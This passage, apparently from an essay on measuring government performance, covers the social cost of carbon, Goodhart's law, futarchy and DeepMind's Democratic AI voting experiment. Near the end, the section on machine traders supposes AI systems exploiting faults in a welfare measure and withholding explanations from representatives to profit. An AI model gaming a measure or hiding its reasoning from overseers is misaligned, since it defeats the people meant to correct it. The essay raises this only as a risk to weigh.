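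Biden's administration revived the working group in 2021 and went back to the Obama figure, adjusted for inflation, while it prepared a new one. EPA's 2023 estimates for a tonne emitted in 2020 are $120 at a starting discount rate of 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%. Mondaq's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, a legal commentary written when EPA first proposed the increase, attributes it largely to the lower discount rate and better science. The Rennert model produces about $80 at 3% and $185 at 2%, which suggests that better science accounts for roughly $30 of the increase and the lower discount rate for the other $105. EPA had evidence for a lower rate, since interest rates had fallen for decades.

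The boiler rule costs $80 for each tonne it prevents, so it would pass with any of the three 2023 figures and fail with every other figure in the table.

Americans pay for American regulations, and many people think a government should put its own citizens first. But if every country ignored harm to foreigners, all of them could end up worse off. Suppose there are ten equal countries, and each tonne emitted by any of them does $10 of damage in every country, or $100 in total, and costs $30 to prevent. A country that counts only its own citizens would not spend $30 to avoid $10 of damage. But if each country prevented one tonne, each would spend $30 and avoid $100 of damage. Whether this happens depends on whether American cuts persuade other countries to make cuts too, which is a question of fact. How much a flood in Bangladesh should matter to an American regulator if nobody reciprocates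 is a question about ends. An official could also count foreign harm at half weight, which would give a figure of about $29, between $7 and $51.

### Extra weight for the poor

None of the figures in the table gives extra weight to losses that fall on poor people. When the working group chose studies for an interim estimate in 2009, it left out those that gave such weight. A dollar of damage to a farmer in Malawi counts the same as a dollar of damage to a hotel owner in Florida, though the loss hurts the farmer much more.

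Economists who want to correct for this multiply each loss by a weight that depends on the loser's income. The Biden administration's 2023 revision of Circular A-4 allowed agencies to do this and suggested a value of 1.4 for η, which also appears in Ramsey's formula. At that value, each dollar lost by someone with a tenth of the average income counts as about $25 (10 to the power of 1.4). Since warming does much of its harm in poor countries, such weights can raise the social cost of carbon several times over. Germany's environment agency uses them in its estimates.

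The usual defence of unweighted figures is that regulators should maximise total net benefits and leave redistribution to the tax system. This works best when the gainers and losers live in the same country at the same time. An American tax cut in 2026 can't compensate a Malawian farmer in 2090. It is also somewhat inconsistent to use η to discount losses to future people because they will be richer, but not to give more weight to losses to people who are poorer now.

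### American policy in late 2026

The United States government no longer has an official social cost of carbon. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump disbanded the working group again and withdrew its estimates. A few days later, the Department of Transportation told its staff to stop using them, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon*. In May, Jeffrey Clark, then the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told all agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark 2025) that the occasions for putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions would be "few to none". Under the guidance, an agency that is legally required to consider emissions should do the minimum the law demands and count only effects within the United States unless the law requires more.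 Even if a court requires the agency to count the tonnes, it should not convert them into dollars.

Clark says that the estimates are too uncertain and would mislead the public. He lists uncertainties about future economic growth, population and technology, the right discount rate, and even whether human emissions are changing the climate. The last contradicts an overwhelming scientific consensus. The others are real, but an agency that is unsure whether the figure is $50 or $200 could publish both. The journalist Lisa Friedman quotes the economist Michael Greenstone, who helped develop the official estimates, as saying that the new policy meant that "feelings, not facts" would guide decisions. His remark is unfair to people who object to the discount rate, but a cost-benefit analysis that gives costs in dollars and climate damage only in tonnes does make the damage easy to ignore.

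Other repeals have reduced the number of rules to which the figure could apply. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the basis for its rules on emissions from vehicles. The White House said this would save Americans $1.3 trillion, as Fischler (2026), in *Trump administration completes rollback of Obama-era greenhouse gas regulations*, reports. In September the agency ended greenhouse gas limits for power plants, a decision that CBS News' *EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants* (2026) expected opponents to challenge in court immediately. In late October, according to Zycher (2026), in *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*, the administration announced that it would rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production. EPA had published its $190 estimate as part of the analysis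 for those limits. The courts have yet to decide many of these disputes, so the policy could change again. Some states still use the idea. In Virginia, the governor's new energy plan includes language about the social cost of carbon, according to Pope (2026), in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*

In his 2025 order, Trump also complained that the figure lacked "a foundation in legislation". This is a reasonable objection about authorship, since Congress never voted on the discount rate or on whether to count harm to foreigners. But it didn't vote to leave climate damage out of the calculations either. Trump changed the measure by executive order in 2017 and 2025, and Biden did so in 2021. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), some members of Congress have doubted that the method followed federal guidance, while others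 have said that the estimates were out of date and too low.

Congress has sometimes avoided this kind of measure on purpose. In January 2026, the EPA decided to stop putting a money value on the health benefits of its air pollution rules. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) argues that the Clean Air Act tells the agency to set standards without weighing industry's costs against health benefits in dollars, and that Congress may have understood how much people dislike pricing lives. Cost-benefit analysis of major rules comes from executive orders dating back to Presidents Carter and Reagan. An official who says one rule performs better than another because it has larger net benefits is therefore using a standard that Congress largely declined to adopt.

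### Values inside other measures

The philosopher of science Julian Reiss thinks the problem is general, not limited to cases like climate change that last for centuries and cross every border. Reiss (2019), in *Expertise, Agreement, and the Nature of Social Scientific Facts*, disputes Brennan's claim that some people have better political judgement in the way that some people are better pilots. A pilot and her passengers share one overriding goal, to arrive safely. Politics involves many conflicting goals, such as wealth and security, and an expert who understands the trade-off has no special insight into which side to favour. The philosopher Iskra Fileva makes a similar point about epidemiologists in the pandemic. Fileva (2022), in *What Do Experts Know*, argues that deciding what to do involves weighing costs against benefits, and that there is no reason to think epidemiologists are experts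 on that.

Reiss also argues that agreeing on a goal doesn't settle what would count as reaching it. He asks whether a society in which everyone except the party elite is poor is more equal than a richer one with a wide spread of incomes. Different indices of inequality can give different answers, and someone has to choose the index. Finally, he argues that experts know much less about how to achieve political goals than pilots know about flying. He cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected roughly 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts and found that they were often only slightly more accurate than chance. An AI that forecast well would answer this last argument, but not the other two.

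National income, an ordinary measure of economic success, illustrates Reiss's point. It adds up dollars, so a rich person's extra dollar counts the same as a poor person's. In a country of ten people, nine might earn $10,000 and one $110,000. A policy that gives the richest person another $20,000 would raise national income by 10%, while one that gives each of the others $1,500 would raise it by less than 7%. The first policy is better if judged by growth, although it does nothing for nine of the ten people.

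Measuring inflation raises a similar problem. Statisticians usually weight prices by total spending, so people who spend more have more influence on the index. Suppose a rich household spends $90,000 a year and a poor one $30,000, and each spends $9,000 on food. If food prices rise by 10% and nothing else changes, the poor household's costs rise by 3% and the rich household's by 1%. Counting the two households equally gives inflation of 2%, but weighting them by spending gives 1.5%.

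Two official American measures of poverty have even disagreed about the direction of change. In 2021 Congress temporarily increased payments to parents through the tax system. The Census Bureau's supplemental measure, which counts taxes and benefits, shows child poverty rising from 5.2% that year to 12.4% in 2022, after the increase had ended. The older official measure ignores tax credits and shows child poverty falling slightly, from 15.3% to 15%. Someone who judged Congress by the older measure would conclude that ending the increase had done no harm.

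Reiss accepts that social science contains facts. He says a claim can be true relative to a set of value judgements and a precise question, which specifies the place, period, alternative policy and indicator. He calls such claims feeble facts, because they may stop being true if any of these things change. Robust facts remain true when some of them change. "Free trade helped Victorian England's economy in the short run, by this index" might be a feeble fact, while "free trade raises national income" would have to be a very robust one. The social cost of carbon is a good example of a feeble fact. It may well be $190 if we use a 2% discount rate, count everyone and use unweighted dollars, but changing any one of these choices changes it a lot.

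In *Political Disagreement and Minimal Epistocracy*, Gibbons (2021) replies that Reiss's argument proves less than it seems to, because voters need many facts that don't come from social science, such as who holds office, what a candidate proposes and how much of the budget goes to foreign aid. Experts don't dispute these facts, and a voter who gets them wrong may vote for something she doesn't want. This is a good answer to the question of which voters know more, but it is much less helpful for deciding which of two governments performs better, since nobody can show that by counting the people who can name their senators.

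### When a measure becomes a target

A good measure can become worse once people's careers depend on it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, noticed that statistical patterns tended to break down when governments used them to steer the economy, a problem economists named Goodhart's law.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans, wanted new patients to get an appointment within 14 days. Managers' bonuses and pay rises depended partly on the waiting times their hospitals reported. In 2014 government inspectors examined the records of 226 patients in Phoenix, Arizona. The hospital had reported an average wait of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, but the inspectors found that the true average was 115 days. They also found 1,700 veterans waiting for an appointment who were not on the official list.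 The head of the department resigned.

Waiting time is a sensible measure of a hospital, but it became unreliable in Phoenix because the staff who recorded the waits worked for people who benefited from short ones. The social cost of carbon has a related weakness. An administration that wants a climate rule to pass or fail can strongly influence the result by choosing the discount rate and whose harm counts, without falsifying anything. An AI system trained to raise a fixed score would have as strong a reason as the Phoenix managers to find ways to raise it without helping anybody.

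### Agreement despite different values

These difficulties don't show that all comparisons of performance are arbitrary. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund lists "primary bads" that any reasonable view would want a government to avoid: war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. He doesn't claim that these are the worst things that can happen. Some Christians may think it much worse for many souls to be damned, but Estlund leaves damnation off the list because other reasonable people reject that belief. He also excludes justified wars, such as wars of self-defence.

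Estlund uses the list of primary bads to argue that people can judge a form of government without first agreeing about justice. If a scientific theory's testable predictions come true, we have some reason to believe its other claims. Similarly, if a form of government reliably avoids famine and needless wars, we have some reason to trust it on matters where people cannot agree on what success would be. Hannon's proposal for judging democracies by famine, growth and health relies on the same inference. Estlund admits that a government could avoid all the primary bads and still be very unjust. He also thinks it would be perverse to judge a government only by how well it protects its own people from these bads, even though its main responsibility is to its citizens. On that view, a social cost of carbon that ignored famine abroad would be a mistake, but one that gave somewhat more weight to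 Americans might not be.

The list of primary bads is better for identifying terrible governments than for comparing good ones. Canada and Denmark, for example, both avoid famine and genocide. If an AI ruled a country like these, we could learn little from the list about whether it was doing better than the parliament it had replaced, unless something went disastrously wrong. It also takes decades to learn how well a form of government avoids rare disasters.

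People with different values can also agree on a policy because it is better by all of their standards. A tonne of methane, the main component of natural gas, sells for about $155 when gas costs $3 per thousand cubic feet. If a company can stop a leak for $100 per tonne saved, doing so is worthwhile even if climate damage is given no value. A rule that costs $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide prevented has benefits that exceed its costs under every official estimate in the table except the $1 figure, which uses a 7% discount rate. In 2015, the White House budget office said that rate was not appropriate for effects that span generations.

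This kind of agreement becomes rarer as people care about more things. Suppose a system's policy has an 80% chance of being better than parliament's on any one measure, and that the measures are independent. With ten measures, the chance that it is better on all of them is about 11%. In practice measures tend to move together, so the chance would be higher, but a system could be much better than parliament on most measures and still leave somebody with a reasonable complaint.

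Many disputes that look like conflicts of values are also partly about facts. According to a scientific report described in Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher* (2026), the economic damage from carbon may be up to four times larger than earlier estimates. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% roughly doubles the social cost of carbon in the Rennert model, so a fourfold error in the damage estimates could matter more than the disagreement about future generations. If an AI settled the factual part, people who wanted a 3% rate and people who wanted a 2% rate might support the same rules.

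### Testing a claim of outperformance

Someone who says that a system outperforms the legislature should be able to say by which measure, who chose it, and whether the system would still do better by other measures that reasonable people might use. The last requirement is Reiss's robustness applied to governments. Suppose a system and a parliament each draw up a ten-year economic programme. Everyone agrees that the system's programme would produce $6 billion more in output and emit 100 million more tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that the programmes are otherwise the same.

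| Social cost of carbon | Cost of the extra emissions | Better programme |
|---|---|---|
| $7 | $0.7 billion | The system's, by $5.3 billion |
| $51 | $5.1 billion | The system's, by $0.9 billion |
| $190 | $19 billion | Parliament's, by $13 billion |

By the official figure of 2021 the system outperforms parliament, and by EPA's figure of 2023 it does not.

Who chooses the measure matters partly because people can choose one after seeing the results. If two governments are equally good and we compare them on ten independent measures, each will almost certainly come out ahead on at least one. A fair comparison would fix the measures in advance, and neither the system's designers nor the legislators whose jobs are at stake should choose them. Voters could choose them, as futarchy proposes. The comparison should also include some measures that nobody had told the system to improve, because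 of what happened in Phoenix.

The hardest part is deciding which measures are reasonable. A single eccentric measure can overturn any ranking if every conceivable one counts, but allowing only one lets whoever chose it decide the ranking. Drawing the boundary is also a decision about ends, though an easier one than choosing a single figure. People who will never agree on whether the discount rate should be 2% or 3% may agree that 7% is too high for damage a century away. In the example, they would also have to agree whether a tonne of carbon does more or less than $60 of harm, since the two programmes tie at that figure.

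## Futarchy: voting on goals and betting on policies

Under futarchy, elected representatives decide how to measure good policy, and people who bet on the results choose the policies. The American economist Robin Hanson invented the scheme and its name. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson 2007), he argues that democracies often adopt policies that hurt most voters because democracies are bad at gathering information, and that betting markets are good at it. Elected representatives would still define a measure of national welfare and oversee the agencies that calculate it, but that would be their only role. People would bet on what the measure would be with a proposed policy and without it. If the bets clearly pointed to a higher figure with the policy, it would become law.

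The measure could be simple. One of Hanson's versions divides the population into groups and adds up the square roots of their incomes, so an extra dollar counts for more if it goes to a poorer group. In the ten-person country, with each person counted as a group, this measure rises by 2.3% if the richest person gets $20,000 and by 5.3% if the other nine get $1,500 each. It therefore ranks the second change higher, although the first adds more to national income. Representatives could add terms for health, leisure, the environment or the welfare of foreigners.

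Hanson trusts bettors more than voters because bettors lose money when they are wrong. Those who know little tend to drop out, and anyone who spots a mistake in the price can profit by correcting it. He cites a finding that betting markets predicted American presidential elections more accurately than major polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. Markets also beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight. In all these cases, the bets did not decide the outcome being forecast.

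### How the bets work

Suppose a country judges policies by an index of income, which now stands at 100, and is considering a job-training programme. In two separate markets, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 for each point of the index in five years' time. The exchange cancels all trades in the first market and returns the money if the programme doesn't become law, and does the same in the second market if it does.

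At the deadline, the contracts cost $104 in the first market and $101 in the second, so the programme becomes law. Everyone who traded in the second market gets their money back. Five years later the index stands at 107. A buyer who paid $104 for a contract receives $107, and the seller loses $3. If the index had reached only 98, the buyer would have lost $6. A trader who expected the programme to leave the index at 100 would have sold contracts at $104, hoping to make $4 on each, and such sales push the price down. The refunds let traders in the first market ignore the possibility that the programme is rejected.

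Ordinary bets can sometimes yield such estimates. If news raises a candidate's chance of dropping out by 20 percentage points and his party's chance of winning by two, the party seems to be ten points more likely to win without him. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) used this method to estimate a gap of about ten points for Platner, a Democratic candidate. The method works only if the news did not change the party's prospects in some other way, so Hanson would rather have people trade the conditional contracts directly.

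Hanson suggests trying the system in companies and government agencies before using it to run a country. A central bank could hold three markets a week, on what would happen if interest rates rose, fell or stayed the same. The government would first have to publish a formula for measuring success. Hanson's example includes growth minus unemployment minus inflation over the next ten years, which treats a point of unemployment as being as bad as a point of inflation.

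A rich company might try to get a law passed by bidding up the price of the contracts that favour it. If it pays $110 for contracts that other people think are worth $104, they can sell to it and expect to make $6 per contract. Hanson argues that would-be manipulators attract better-informed traders and can make prices more accurate, and he cites laboratory experiments that support this. His argument assumes that other traders have enough money to take the opposite side and can tell that the company isn't acting on better information.

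### What a price gap means

The main technical objection to futarchy applies even if nobody manipulates the market. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and income will be 110 in a boom and 90 in a slump. The finance ministry, which has better figures than anyone else, is considering an opera house that would not affect income. It would build the opera house in 80% of booms but only 20% of slumps.

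If the ministry builds the opera house, there is an 80% chance of a boom, so traders should pay $106 for a contract in the first market (80% of 110 plus 20% of 90). If it does not, the chance of a boom is 20%, and they should pay $94 in the second. The $12 gap makes the opera house look like a good investment, although it adds nothing to income. The markets would favor building it even if it lowered income by five points, by $101 to $94. They could also reject a helpful policy, such as emergency loans to firms. If the ministry offered the loans in 20% of booms and 80% of slumps, and they raised income by five points, contracts would trade at $99 with the loans and $106 without them.

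The traders in this example are not making a mistake, since anyone who paid the same price in both markets would lose money. But the contracts pay according to what happens when the government adopts a policy, and the government needs to know what the policy would cause. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, gave an early general statement of this problem. In its example, whether Kim Jong-Un stays in power affects both Hillary Clinton's chance of becoming president and the risk of a nuclear attack on America. Bettors would then link her election to an attack even if she did nothing to cause it.

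Hanson had recognised the problem in his own work, and his main answer is to let the market make the decision. The ministry's private figures would then not affect whether the country built the opera house. Approval would therefore not be a sign of a boom, and traders should pay about $100 in both markets. If officials keep the decision, Hanson would let them trade too, so that the prices reflect what they know.

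The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, replies that letting the market decide does not solve the problem, because traders still have to think about what other traders may find out. Dynomight imagines a market where people bet on whether each of two coins will land heads. The coin with the more expensive contract when the market closes gets flipped, and trades on the other coin are cancelled. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better choice, but a contract on coin B can be worth more. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will collapse, coin A will be flipped instead, and the buyer will get her money back. If they discover that B always lands heads, she will make a profit.

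Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, which Hanson discusses in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Bailey revealed the truth about coin B a day before the market closed. Until then people bid far more for B than for A, as Dynomight had predicted, but the closing prices were right because by then everyone knew what B was. Dynomight then proposed a version in which the market closes at a random time, equally likely to be before or after the truth comes out.

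In 1,000 runs, the market closes before the truth about coin B comes out in 500. B has the higher price, so it gets flipped, and it lands heads in 295 of them. In the other 500, the truth comes out first. B gets flipped in the 295 where it always lands heads, and buyers get refunds in the other 205. B therefore lands heads in 590 of the 795 runs in which the bet stands, so a contract on it is worth about 74 cents, compared with 60 cents for A. When the market closes early, B gets flipped even though A is more likely to land heads. The difference is only one percentage point here, but a coin B with just a 45% chance of always landing heads would still trade at about 62 cents, above A.

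Hanson agrees that prices are badly biased in these cases, and says this happens because information arrives after people trade but before someone makes the decision. His remedy is to hold a new market just before each time a decision could be made, with "wait" as one of the options. This would work for the coins but would be harder for governments. News about the economy arrives every day, and one of Hanson's suggestions in 2007 was to compare average prices over two consecutive weeks so that a random jump in price could not cause a law to pass. A shorter period leaves less time for news to arrive but makes the price easier to distort.

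Another remedy is to make some decisions at random. In *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the market approves. This helps a lot if traders are almost sure of approval, since nearly every rejection would then be random. It does little in the opera house example, where the gap would shrink only from $12 to about $11.40. A reader of the post pointed out that the trades may need to depend on the random choice itself. If the contracts in the second market counted only when chance had blocked an approved opera house, 80% of those cases would be booms too, so both prices would be $106 and the false gap would vanish. But traders in the second market would get their money back at least 95% of the time, which gives them little reason to do research.

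*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the option with the highest forecast can fail to reward honest forecasts. Rules that choose partly at random can reward them, and can still make the option with the highest forecast very likely to be chosen. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that, in some decision markets, a well-informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by getting the worse option chosen.

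For example, suppose that policy A is worth 70 and its contracts already cost $70, while policy B is worth 60 but its contracts cost only $30. One trader knows this, and each contract he buys raises the price by $1. If he stops buying B at its true value of $60, A wins and he gets a refund. If he keeps buying until the price reaches $71, B wins, and he has bought 41 contracts at an average of $50. Each contract then pays $60, so he makes a profit of $410 and the country gets the worse policy. Other traders could stop him by selling B, but only if they also know what it is worth.

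Hanson and Dynomight largely agree on when the selection problem occurs, but Hanson thinks it is usually small, while Dynomight thinks market prices deserve no more trust than a correlation in a survey. Hanson has said he hopes to run laboratory experiments to find out which rules work best. For now, letting the market decide seems to remove the simplest version of the problem, in which officials know more than traders, but not the version in which some traders know more than others.

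### Trials in blockchain organisations

The best-documented live trial of futarchy comes from Optimism, an organisation that runs a blockchain network and gives grants to software projects that use it. In 2025 it had a market and its usual committee, the Grants Council, each choose five projects from the same list of 22. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, each winner would get a grant of 100,000 of the organisation's own tokens. The measure was the 84-day growth in the dollar value of assets deposited with each project on Optimism's family of blockchains. Optimism took this measure from a goal it had already set for that season, so nobody voted on it for the trial.

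| Project | Growth the market forecast | Market's rank | Council's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 1 | 2 |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 2 | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 3 | 6 |
| Avantis | $44 million | 4 | Below 10 |
| Polynomial | $41.2 million | 5 | Below 10 |
| Extra Finance | $39.7 million | 7 | 1 |
| Reservoir | $38.8 million | 8 | 5 |
| Gyroscope | $37.4 million | 10 | 4 |

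The market's five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's five. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of being chosen. The market picked the two projects that grew most, but also the one that did worst among all those either side chose. A random choice of five projects would have included Balancer & Beets 23% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the market was better than the council at picking projects.

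The forecasts were very poor. Traders predicted total growth of about $239 million for the market's five projects, and a commenter on Optimism's findings put the actual figure at about $31 million. Rocket Pool, the market's favourite and the council's second choice, recorded no growth, apparently because people confused deposits in the project with deposits of a token it issues. Optimism suggests that traders exaggerated because they were using play money and had nothing to lose, and that some may have been trying to win grants for projects they liked.

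In Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, the council's side disputed the comparison, arguing that most of the gain came from rising cryptocurrency prices and that Balancer & Beets had lost deposits when measured in the cryptocurrency ether rather than dollars. Council members also said they had received little information about how the projects would use the money. Optimism's staff replied that the council had been free to run its usual process.

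The trial did not really test whether the grants caused any growth. According to Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, forecasters were asked how much each project would grow if it received a grant. A project that would gain $40 million even without a grant would rank above one that would gain $20 million with a grant and nothing without one. Hanson's system would compare each project's growth with and without a grant.

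Few of the traders belonged to the community whose money they were allocating. After removing 4,122 suspected bots, Optimism counted 430 forecasters, 88.6% of whom had never taken part in its governance before. Optimism rewarded the most successful forecasters mainly for their percentage profit, which had a 75% weight (*Announcing Forecaster Rewards*, 2025).

MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, has used futarchy with real money since late 2023. Traders buy and sell its token in a "pass" market and a "fail" market for several days, and a proposal passes if the average price in the pass market is higher by a set margin. MetaDAO therefore judges proposals by the price of its token, which suits an organisation whose members mostly want that price to rise. Members who dislike a result can also sell their tokens and leave, which is much harder for citizens of a country. No one can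 see what the token would have been worth if MetaDAO had decided the same proposals by an ordinary vote.

### Whose laws are they?

In Christiano's idea of democracy, citizens choose the aims and others find the means. Futarchy fits this idea better than any existing government does. It also addresses Landa and Pevnick's worry that voters can't tell whether officials are pursuing the chosen aims, because bettors who pursue different aims lose money. If authorship means choosing the aims, citizens would have it under futarchy.

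But they would have little idea of what they were authorising. Someone who supports a 2% inflation target knows that the Bank of England will pursue it mainly by changing interest rates, whereas a vote for a welfare measure could lead to almost any law. Hanson says in *Futarchy* that the result could be anything from extreme socialism to a state that does almost nothing. He means this as evidence that the scheme is neutral, but it also brings citizens close to promising today to want whatever a ruler will want tomorrow, which Rousseau thought impossible. Unlike Rousseau's ruler, though, the bettors have to serve a goal the citizens have chosen.

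Citizens also care about some laws for their own sake, regardless of their effects on income or health. Hanson would let representatives include in the measure a penalty for violating rights. Suppose they set the penalty for abolishing juries in minor trials at 0.3 points, and bettors expect abolition to raise the rest of the measure by 0.4 points. Futarchy would then abolish those juries. A member of parliament who had thought 0.3 was about right might decide it was too low when she saw the actual bill, but she could only try to change the measure. Hanson would also allow the constitution to protect some rights absolutely, with courts rejecting any policy that violated them.

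Representatives could bypass the bettors by adding ten points to the welfare measure if the government builds a particular road. Hanson wants courts to strike out such terms, because otherwise they would bring back ordinary legislation. This keeps ends and means apart, but it takes away the simplest way for citizens to get a law they want. It also requires judges to decide whether "no child should work in a factory" is a goal or a policy.

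The people who write the measure might therefore matter more than the people who vote for it. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that in blockchain organisations a handful of parties could determine the values built into a futarchy decision, even if the members approve it in a routine vote. Optimism's trial is a small example, because whoever chose to count deposits in dollars helped to make Balancer & Beets a success.

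Representatives can rewrite a faulty measure, but perhaps too late to stop a serious mistake. Hanson proposes a second market where people bet on the measure as it will stand in, say, a year. Suppose the measure leaves out clean air, and a proposed factory would raise the measure by two points. If bettors think that representatives will add clean air within the year, and that the factory would lower the new measure by one point, the second market vetoes the factory. The decision then takes account of the judgement citizens are expected to make later. Like the simulated oracle, this relies on a guess about what people would want, but here the later choices of real representatives show whether the guess was right.

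Rewriting the measure would not cancel old bets. Hanson would have the agencies keep calculating every past version until all the bets on it had paid out, so that politicians couldn't cheat bettors. Laws passed under an old version would also stay in force unless bettors expected repeal to raise the new measure. Citizens could therefore change their choice of goals at the next election, but they would have no direct power over any single law unless they abolished futarchy.

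### When the traders are machines

Hanson's rule doesn't require traders to be human. In *My Best Idea* (2026), he writes that reliably competent government would reshape the world even if powerful AI arrives soon. If AI systems did most of the trading, citizens would still choose the measure, so on Christiano's account they would author the laws as much as before. Prices might also improve. Hanson attributes the selection problem to information that arrives between the trades and the decision, and an AI that read all the economic news as it came out would leave less of it.

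However, pushing up the price of a worse policy works best for a trader who knows much more than anyone else, and an AI might be that trader. Many AI traders built on the same model would also tend to make the same errors, and nobody would be left to bet against them.

Better traders would also make faults in the measure more dangerous. Hanson admits that bettors will support policies that raise the measured figure without raising real welfare, and says that businesses cope with the same problem when they reward managers for results. But suppose one possible policy in 1,000 exploits such a fault. A parliament that considers 100 bills a year would come across one about once a decade, while AI systems that drafted and priced 100,000 proposals a year would find about 100. Hanson's illustrative rules would also reward the search, since a proposer pays $100,000 and gets back ten times that if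 the market approves the proposal.

Human representatives would have to notice each fault in the welfare measure before they could correct it. A price shows what traders expect but not why. Hanson sees some advantage in this, because voters could keep their comfortable illusions about politics. But it would seriously hinder a representative trying to work out why the market had approved a 900-page law. She could ask the traders, but an AI that had found a profitable fault in the welfare measure would lose money if it explained the fault before it had finished buying.

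## Redistribution rules designed by an AI and chosen by vote

Under futarchy, representatives have to write down a measure of welfare, and traders can profit from whatever it leaves out. An alternative is to train an AI to design rules that people will vote for, without telling it what a good rule is. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried this with a small game about sharing money.

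### The investment game

Four people play a game of ten rounds. In each round, every player receives some coins and decides how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. If the rule divides it equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin she puts in. She does best by giving nothing while the others give, but if nobody gives, the fund is empty and nobody gains from it.

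In most groups, one player received ten coins in every round and the other three received two, four, six or eight each. In the remaining groups, everyone received ten. Which player received more was random, and nothing a player did could change it.

Koster and colleagues started with three rules that resemble familiar political positions. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule returns to each player what she put in, plus 60%. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their coins they gave, so someone who gives all four of her coins gets twice as much as someone who gives five of his ten.

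Suppose the rich player has ten coins and gives five, while the others have four each and give all four. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

| Rule | Paid to the rich player | Rich player's coins after the round | Each poorer player's coins after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

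The liberal egalitarian rule looks best for the poorer players if the rich player keeps contributing, but no contribution can leave him with more than the ten coins he would have by giving nothing. If he stops giving, each poorer player gets 6.4 coins, the same as under the libertarian rule.

Real players behaved much like this in a first experiment with 756 people. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poorer players learned to give more, but rich players in unequal groups did not. Contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule. Rich players gave more over time under the libertarian rule, but it left a wide gap between rich and poor. A popular rule therefore has to prevent free-riding and narrow that gap without discouraging the richest player from contributing.

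### How the system learned from votes

Training the AI on live players would have taken too long, so the researchers simulated them. They trained neural networks on records from earlier games, about 4,000 in all, to predict what a person would contribute next, given everyone's coins, contributions and payments so far.

The model also had to predict votes. The earlier games had shown that a player's vote depended mostly on how much a rule paid her relative to the coins she received. In the model, a player has about an 80% chance of voting for a rule that pays her one round's worth of coins more than its rival over the whole game. One round's worth is ten coins for the rich player and two for someone who receives two coins a round. Moving six coins from the rich player to the other three, two each, would therefore raise the expected number of votes from two out of four to about 2.7. But the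 AI could not take everything from the rich player, because the simulated rich players, like the real ones, gave less when giving did not pay.

The AI then played many thousands of simulated games, adjusting how it divided the fund to win more votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. The researchers chose that rule as the opponent because it had beaten every other mixture of the three standard rules in a simulated tournament. They tested the AI's rule on real people, added the new records to the training data and repeated the process. They gave the AI no memory of earlier rounds so they could describe its rule as a simple map from contributions to payments.

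### What the players chose

New groups of four played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, in random order, and then voted for the rule they wanted to play under again for more money. Each vote added 25 percentage points to the chance that its rule would be used in the final rounds, so nobody gained by voting tactically.

| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes cast | Share for the AI's rule |
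|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| A rule from an AI trained on perfectly selfish, rational players | 736 | 57% |
| Trained human referees | 244 | 62% |

The paper reports 2,508 players in the first three comparisons, but the votes add up to 3,260. The larger number fits better with the paper's total of 4,776 people for its first three experiments.

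The AI's narrowest win was against the liberal egalitarian rule, the best of the standard rules, and the result depended heavily on how unequal the players' starting coins were. The AI's rule won 64.5% of the votes in groups where everyone started with ten coins and 54.5% in moderately unequal groups. In the most unequal groups it won 47.4%, which was not reliably different from half.

The AI trained on rational players produced a rule that paid out mostly to the three poorer players. The rule failed, though it should have safely won three votes out of four, because the rich player quickly stopped contributing and everyone ended up with less. For the last comparison, the researchers trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund themselves and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Unlike the AI, these referees could remember who had contributed in earlier rounds, but they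 responded less to contributions than the AI did and gave too little to poorer players who had put in most of what they had.

The winning rule was a version of the liberal egalitarian one with a penalty. It paid people according to the fraction of their coins they gave, so a poor player who gave both her coins did well. But anyone who gave less than about half got almost nothing back. This moved money towards players who had started with less while giving the rich player a reason to keep contributing. The groups did well on both total earnings and equality.

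### The AI Economist

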